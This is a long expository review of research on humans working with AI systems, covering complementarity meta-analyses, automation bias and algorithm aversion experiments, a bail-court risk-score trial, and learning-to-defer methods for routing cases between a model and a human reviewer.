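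The potential gain was therefore large, but Shi and colleagues mostly failed to achieve it. They tried 260 set-ups for choosing automatically between the human and the AI answer. Even with the best rule in each set-up, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Showing people the model's suggestions reduced the independence that made them useful. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, they were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. They also did 7.3 points better on the questions Sonnet got right. In the override formula, both *c* and *f* fell, and overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. The comparison was observational, so something other than the suggestions may explain part of the change. But a small change in overall accuracy can hide a large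 loss in people's ability to catch the machine's mistakes.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes forecasting experiments that tried to fix this by telling the model to think differently from people, for example by correcting for likely human errors, arguing against the obvious view, or relying on different information. Several of these instructions shifted the correlation, but it went from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task. The paper's theory predicts little or no improvement while the correlation stays positive. The referee example left room for gains even at a correlation of 0.5, but it assumed a perfect referee, which a real forecaster doesn't have.

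Overlap does further damage if the person doesn't notice it. Imagine a claims reviewer who reads a suspicious invoice, then sees that the AI also suspects fraud, and becomes nearly certain. If the AI was reacting to the same invoice, she has counted one piece of evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the cost. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision of her background knowledge, her own reading and the AI's signal, and let *T* be their sum. If she treats the two signals as independent when they overlap by an amount λ, her expected loss is

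1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

When all three precisions equal 1, her background knowledge combined with either her own reading or the AI's signal gives a loss of 1/2. With no overlap, combining all three cuts the loss to 1/3. With complete overlap (λ = 1), the loss is 5/9, so she would have done better without seeing the AI's signal. The break-even point is λ = 3/4. A reviewer who knew about the overlap could discount the AI's signal and would do no worse by seeing it.

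### What the experiments have found

The largest summary of the evidence is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who combined 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They express each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, roughly the step from the 50th percentile to the 70th), which is called augmentation. But there was no synergy on average, because in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

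The synergy figure rests on 171 effects from 54 experiments, much less evidence than the augmentation figure. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, it shrank to −0.20 but stayed negative. The baseline is also slightly unfair to the pair, because it is the score of whichever did better in that experiment, the person or the AI, and in a small experiment some of that lead will be luck. I expect this exaggerates the loss a little but probably doesn't create it.

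Their earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found much the same thing with older technology. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on systems that classified or predicted things. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. The margins of error of the two synergy figures overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't good evidence that teamwork has become worse, but the figures do suggest that better models haven't made synergy the normal result.

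The averages conceal a large difference between cases. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was +0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. One of the experiments it covers shows the difference neatly, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for more than one task:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
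|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding whether to overrule the AI. This fits the override formula, which depends on how well a person's objections match the machine's errors.

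The type of task may matter too. In a 2024 analysis, tasks that involved choosing between set options showed a loss (−0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (+0.19). The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

A more practical lead is division of labour, where the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance. The 2026 analysis included more experiments that divided the work, and found that doing so was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. However, it tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in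 other ways. Division of labour is therefore a promising idea to test in new experiments, but it is not yet proven to work.

The 2026 analysis also excludes unpublished work and anything not in English. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which often happens when disappointing results stay unpublished. The experiments varied so much that the average poorly predicts the result in any particular workplace. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the checks on their work were reassuring but small. The human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from another developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it rechecked.

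### The case for letting the machine decide alone

An early argument for leaving people out came from the psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and concluded that the formulas usually did at least as well. Campagner and colleagues formalize one of his assumptions as the condition that the algorithm is better than the person both at detecting a disease when it is present and at ruling it out when it is absent. If that holds, it is hard to object that the algorithm merely makes fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other.

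Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, people are prone to see such exceptions where there are none. In the override formula, *c* counts the real exceptions that the reviewer spots, and *f* counts the ones she imagines.

The case against human review gets stronger as machines improve. If a machine is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors still lowers accuracy if she spoils more than about one right answer in 2,500. Few people are that disciplined, and review also costs money and slows every decision. The −0.54 average from the 2024 analysis suggests that when the machine is better than the person, adding the person usually does harm in practice.

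I think the best reply is that nobody knows *a* for certain. Suppose the accuracy of the insurer's machine drops from 99% to 90% because a hospital changes its billing forms. The reviewer, who had been reducing the number of right decisions by 59 in every 10,000, would now increase it by 310. On these numbers, keeping her would produce more right decisions overall if the machine spent more than about 16% of its time in the worse condition. That is a large share of the time, and checking a random sample of claims might reveal the drop more cheaply. But the example shows that a machine's average accuracy under test is not enough to justify removing the reviewer.

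It remains unsettled whether machines predict defendants' behavior better than judges do. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or reoffend. They cite a review of six pretrial tools with accuracy scores from 0.64 to 0.73. Roughly, this means that given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, a tool would rank the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparisons with judges have had mixed results. A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that isn't in the data, but may also be influenced by a defendant's manner or her own tiredness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on actual decisions.

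### A trial of risk scores in a bail court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a score that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula turns the predictions into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases and always made the final decision.

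A judge's errors are hard to count in this setting because nobody learns what a defendant given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation gets around this problem when comparing the judge with and without the score. Since chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. If a smaller proportion of one group was released this way and stayed out of trouble, the judge must have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on a larger proportion of that group. The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so when comparing the score alone with the judge, the researchers could only calculate a range within which the difference must lie.

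The interim data covered 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% of the time when the judge had. The score had some influence on the judge's decisions but didn't make them measurably more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect.

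Following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have meant requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved. Llama 3, a language model from Meta that received the same information about each defendant, also recommended cash bail too often. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied the weight they gave to each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. They tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better.

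This is good evidence against replacing that judge with that score, but weaker evidence about machines in general, because the score is a simple points system, Llama 3 is an old model that saw only the same short list of facts, and the data came from one county. The harshness was also partly a human choice, because the formula that produces the recommendation depends on how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate. A more lenient formula might have done better with the same predictions.

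### Synergy as evidence about a process

If synergy is so hard to achieve, perhaps researchers should stop aiming for it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept much of the criticism of synergy as a goal. It lacks a good theory. Nobody can measure it while making a decision, because that requires knowing the right answers. It is only relative, so a bad doctor and a bad AI system can achieve it by being slightly less bad together, even if they treat some groups of patients unfairly. A tiny gain counts as success even if it took hours of extra work.

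Ferrario and colleagues defend a more limited role for better joint performance, as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI system are reliable together. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that someone is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable for the task in question, and they treat the person and the AI as one process. A patient can't check a diagnosis, but she can reasonably ask whether this way of combining a doctor with an AI system has a good record. If the pair has repeatedly done better than either alone, that counts in its favour, along with proper testing, training and monitoring.

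One example is Jack, a mathematics student who uses an unreliable chatbot for his exercises. He makes it show its steps, checks them against his textbook, and often catches its mistakes, while it sometimes catches his. His classmate Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework, has some reason to trust the answers Jack gets this way, even though he'd have little reason to trust the chatbot alone. Lloyd would have more reason to trust them if someone had tested the chatbot properly on mathematics.

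On this account, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. No partnership can improve on a perfect machine, and a person who simply followed its output would still be part of a reliable process. This makes the defence more plausible, but a machine working alone can also have an excellent record, so someone who wants to remove the human reviewer could accept the whole theory. The defence supports pairings that have already shown a gain but gives no reason to expect one from an untested pairing. Ferrario and colleagues also accept that updating the AI can weaken the evidence, so an insurer that replaces its model can't simply rely on the old record.

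They want researchers to report the size of any gain and the resources it took, and to call synergy efficient only if the gain per unit of resources exceeds a threshold that the institution has set and justified. In the first row of the insurance example, the reviewer adds 105 correct decisions per 10,000 claims. If she spends two minutes on each claim, each additional correct decision takes a little over three hours of her time. That time might be well spent on claims about cancer treatment but not on claims about cracked phone screens.

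## How people come to accept machine output they should reject

When a claims reviewer misses an AI system's error because of automation bias, she could have caught it. She sometimes misses other errors because the paperwork would have misled anyone.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), 75% of the pilots did so, even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The automation seems to explain most of the errors, but some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine without it.

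An error of commission is acting on a wrong cue from a machine, such as by shutting down the wrong engine. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no cue. For example, a plane on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude, and the pilot doesn't correct it because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the difference. An insurer's fraud detector can cause both errors. A reviewer may refuse an honest claim because the software flagged it, or pay a fraudulent one because the software didn't. Omissions are probably harder to find afterwards, since many organisations look closely only at the cases their software flags.

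An error counts as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues take "accessible" to mean that a person with the expertise her job requires could have recognised the contradiction if she had tried. An operator whose workload leaves her no time to check therefore doesn't show automation bias, even if she approves the same mistakes as an operator who had time.

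### Too little effort or too much trust

Mosier and her colleague Linda Skitka thought that people made these errors to save effort. In a 1998 paper, Mosier's team described the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Checking every instrument is tiring, and relying on the cue is easier. On this account, a pilot can be misled by the checklist even without a high opinion of it, because she stops looking once she has an answer from it.

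In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued instead that automation bias comes from overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. John Lee and Katrina See had described in 2004 how people come to treat automated systems as highly capable because of the systems' reputation or good experiences with them. Such trust can persist even after people learn of a system's errors. In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but explaining why the aid might err made them trust it more.

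The two accounts predict different behaviour. If people are saving effort, they won't look at the contrary evidence, and making it easier to see should help. If they trust the machine too much, they may look at the evidence and still follow the machine.

Skitka's own results suggest that both accounts are right, with trust mattering most when checking is easy and effort mattering most when it is hard. In a study published in 2000, she and her colleagues found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and making errors of commission. The same belief had strongly predicted whether people followed a computer against the evidence in their earlier work, where the evidence was easy to see.

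People can also follow a machine to protect themselves, even when they don't trust it and aren't trying to save effort. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers didn't regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable but still preferred to use them, because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. In the United States, a doctor who prescribes against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may be flagged as an overprescriber. This kind of deference looks just like automation bias from the outside, but paying closer attention or calibrating trust better wouldn't change it.

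### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two accounts to distinguish two kinds of automation bias. Weak automation bias is following the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias is following it after seeing that evidence. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing an insurance claim because the illness began before the policy did. A reviewer who refuses the claim without opening the hospital's letter, which gives a later date for the illness, shows weak bias. A reviewer who reads the letter, notices the date and still refuses the claim shows strong bias. They think the first reviewer is negligent, while the second has deferred to the machine, which raises separate moral questions.

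In a 2017 experiment by David Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. Students made errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice to be wrong.

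Strong bias is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to know what a person thought just before the machine influenced her. A 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues comes close. Participants judged from a stranger's record how likely the stranger was to cooperate in a game, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they were advised to by what they believed was an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

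Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the user feels. Someone who doubts her own judgment can therefore still be wrong to follow a machine with a good record. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that a small-business owner with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with incomes like this, but she follows it because it has usually been right. Her low confidence doesn't excuse her, because she had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

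A person who switches to a wrong answer on a machine's advice has not necessarily trusted the machine too much. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the machine is right about 79% of the time. A reviewer with no other information should therefore accept the machine's answer in every disagreement, even though about one in five of her changes would turn a right answer into a wrong one. To show that people defer too much, researchers have to compare the harmful changes with the helpful ones.

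### Counting helpful and harmful changes of mind

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. This estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was real and made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images.

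The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so participants would have got more of the 67 right by keeping their first answers.

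The AI still improved their estimates overall. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. Both results can be true because moving from 24% to 26% crosses the line, while a large improvement from 90% to 70% doesn't.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the participant's first estimate was already wrong. Among the cases where the AI could have misled someone, the rate must have been higher. However, some participants would have gone from a right estimate to a wrong one in the second round even without AI, because their estimates vary from day to day. No group repeated the task unaided, so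 it is impossible to say how many of the 38 changes the AI caused.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat these 38 cases as strong bias because the participants had already judged correctly on their own. But the participants had made those judgments two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Klingbeil's game is better evidence, because its participants gave their own view just before they got the advice.

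A fairer measure separates the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. Suppose two claims reviewers, Carla and Dana, each write down an answer before seeing the AI's. Each disagrees with the AI on 50 claims, of which the AI gets 40 right and 10 wrong.

| | Carla | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI when it is right | 30 of 40 (75%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Keeps her own answer when the AI is wrong | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
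| Total switches | 32 | 32 |
| Net gain in right answers | 28 | 16 |

Both reviewers switch to the AI's answer equally often, so a manager who only counted switches would see no difference between them. The two percentages show that Carla is better at telling good advice from bad. Reliance is fully appropriate only if both percentages are 100%. Always following the AI gives 100% and 0%, and always ignoring it gives the reverse.

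Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues use measures of this kind in *Under what influence* to analyse four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but agreement was a poor indicator of whether the AI had improved their decisions.

For estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves. If *I* is her first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* her final estimate, it equals

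(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. The formula gives no answer if she and the AI agreed from the start, and it gives a negative number if she moves away from the advice. Some researchers avoid negative numbers by dividing the size of her move by that size plus her final distance from the advice. But this version doesn't distinguish moves toward the advice from moves away from it. The pathologist scores 0.25 whether she moves up from 20% to 25% or down to 10%.

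Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same experiment at greater length in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the participant's own first estimate. They call this anchoring bias, the tendency to give too much weight to information seen first. But they note that giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of 50% is generally rational. A weight near 50% therefore doesn't show bias unless the AI was clearly worse than the participants or tended to make the same mistakes as they did.

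### When a chatbot is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 members of the public in three preregistered experiments. Participants tried to solve seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

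Some participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

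Participants consulted the chatbot on a little more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their self-rated confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, so many participants who followed it would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong. If it affected only the people who consulted it, the drop was about 27 points on the problems where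 they did so. That is a serious loss, but it means people lost a right answer in roughly a quarter of the consultations where the chatbot was wrong, not four-fifths.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. This lowered their accuracy, partly because unanswered problems counted as wrong, but it didn't make them more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% without a time limit). Similarly, a ten-second limit didn't increase the number of harmful changes the pathologists made, although they ended up further from the truth when they made one.

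In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of it. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the problems where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, compared with 64.2% on a problem they had to do without it.

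This improvement doesn't show whether people follow machines from laziness or from trust, because the experiment always combined payment with feedback. The money gave people a reason to make more effort, while the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, which should have reduced their trust. Paying some people without telling them their results, and telling others their results without paying them, could separate the two explanations.

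### Experts and trained users

Expertise offers some protection. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI. But in Mosier's 1998 study, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

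Training in AI use may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

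Doctors who received flawless recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. It shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, which would also be true of advice from a flawed textbook. It doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without advice, or whether the course had made them harder to mislead. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy below the baseline.

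### The effect of an AI label

None of these medical experiments shows that people followed the advice *because* it came from a machine, which is what deference means. Testing that requires giving people the same advice and changing only its source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

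Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The teachers were randomly told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader, and then gave their own mark.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

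This experiment supports the overtrust account, because checking took almost no effort and the label still affected teachers' marks. But the effect was less than a third of a mark and appeared in only one direction. Its cause is also unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI grader as more competent than a harsh colleague, but elsewhere they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both situations. They also asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying those marks.

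The AI label had its clearest effects on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups and other teachers were uncertain. Still, the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are better at reviewing AI output.

### When people trust machines too little

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in 2015. In their experiments, people could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or human ones. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

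Other research shows people underusing advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a finding that people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, when 50% would often be better. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54% of the way. In the MRI study that *Under what influence* covers, clinicians held so firmly to their first answers that they lost much of the AI's potential benefit. Even in the pathology experiment, the researchers remarked that participants were mostly unwilling to adopt recommendations that contradicted their first judgment, whether the AI was right or wrong.

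Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same person. Someone who hasn't noticed a machine's errors has little reason to check it, but may stop listening to it after seeing an obvious one. Neither reaction reflects how reliable the machine is. Errors don't always lead to aversion, though. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who got feedback became better at rejecting wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

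People may also follow advice when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands. They found no automation bias in any of them, as participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. They call this selective adherence.

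Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment tested civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. The finding about stereotypes therefore comes from one experiment and may not apply to officials. If it does apply in some offices, counting how often officials override the machine won't reveal it, because an official could override half of the recommendations and still follow exactly the ones that fit her prejudices.

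### From planted errors to ordinary work

Planting errors lets researchers randomly assign who gets bad advice, so they can be confident that the advice caused any difference in people's judgments. It also gives them enough errors to study. If a machine is wrong once in 500 cases, an experiment in which 40 doctors each judge 10 cases would probably contain at most one error.

The error rates in these experiments are unrealistically high. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations that one group received were flawed, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time. Suppose people abandon a right answer in 30% of the cases where a machine is wrong. A machine with a 50% error rate would mislead them in 150 of 1,000 cases, while one with a 2% error rate would do so in 6. The experiments estimate how often people abandon a right answer when the machine is wrong, but the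 harm in practice depends just as much on how often the machine is wrong.

The 30% may also depend on the error rate. An error every few minutes gives people a chance to become suspicious, but they may stop checking software that has been right for months. Laboratory studies could therefore underestimate how easily people miss rare errors. They could also overestimate it, because a doctor at work has a patient in front of her, colleagues to ask and more to lose. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists, notes that its participants judged written descriptions instead of actual images.

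The type of error also matters. A planted error may be more obvious than a real one, or more tempting, like those Shaw and Nave chose. The pathology experiment avoided this problem by using a real model's mistakes, but it left out the clinical background a pathologist would normally have.

People can be better off with a machine even when its wrong advice has a large effect on them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong ones lowered it by 14.3. If people behaved the same way regardless of the error rate, access to the chatbot would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it did better overall than people without.

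Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% of the cases patients were given unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. The study shows that clinicians accept software errors in practice, but it doesn't show how many would have misread the tracings without the software.

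During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. This fits the definition of strong bias, but, as with other accidents, there is no way to know what the same crews would have done without the system.

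In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair judgment of the medical evidence. Experiments have shown repeatedly that wrong advice can lead people, including experts, to give up correct answers. Measuring how often this happens in a particular clinic or office would require recording people's answers before they see the machine's, and later checking which were right.

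## Deciding in advance which cases go to the person and which to the machine

A reviewer who checks everything a machine produces spends most of her time on answers that were already right, and the wrong ones can mislead her. The alternative is to let the machine decide some cases by itself and have a person decide the rest, ideally without seeing the machine's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found this division of labour promising but unproven. Its success depends on sending the right cases to the person.

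### Teaching a model when to hand over a case

In rejection learning, which computer scientists have studied since 1970, the machine hands over cases where its confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) that this rule ignores how good the person is at those cases. They imagine a model that is bad at recognising melanomas (a type of skin cancer) that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off when the model answers, even when its confidence is low.

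Learned deferral means training a model to hand certain cases to a person, taking into account what that person is good at. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) developed the theory further. An insurer using this method would need the details of each past claim, the right decision, and the human reviewer's decision. From these, the model learns both how to decide claims and which ones to hand over.

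Training aims to minimise the errors of the model and the reviewer together. Let *r* be 1 if a claim goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model keeps it. The joint loss is the average over all claims of

(1 − *r*) × (1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0) + *r* × (1 if the reviewer is wrong, otherwise 0)

For each claim, only the mistakes of whoever decides it count. Rejection learning replaces the reviewer's mistakes with a fixed penalty for each claim referred to her, which amounts to assuming that she is equally reliable on every claim.

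Mozannar and Sontag prove that, to minimize the joint loss, the model should hand over a claim when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right on claims like it. Suppose the model gives a claim with a handwritten hospital bill a 70% chance of being valid, and the reviewer has been right on 85% of such claims. The model should hand it over, which cuts the chance of an error from 30% to 15%. If she had been right on only 60% of them, the model should decide the claim itself. The reviewer may do better because she can phone the hospital. To apply the rule, the model needs an estimate of how often she is right, but not of what she would learn from the call.

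The rule's advantage over simple uncertainty is easier to see with a mix of claims:

| Kind of claim | Number | Model right | Reviewer right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 97% | 92% | Model |
| Handwritten bill | 200 | 70% | 85% | Reviewer |
| Foreign hospital | 100 | 60% | 50% | Model |

The model alone would get 879 of these 1,000 claims right, and the reviewer alone would get 864 right. Splitting the claims between them by the optimal rule would raise the total to 909. If the model instead handed over every claim it was less than 75% sure of, the reviewer would also receive the foreign claims, and the total would fall to 899 even though she would be reviewing more claims.

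To make this trainable, Mozannar and Sontag add "hand over" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for the right answer on every past claim, and also for handing over if the reviewer got that claim right. They prove that this leads to the optimal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

An insurer could instead train a model in the usual way, estimate the reviewer's accuracy separately, and compare it with the model's for each claim. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. In their example, a simple model can't fit two groups of cases at once, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained without regard to the expert does badly on both groups. If training takes the expert's record into account, the model leaves the larger group to her and does well on the smaller one.

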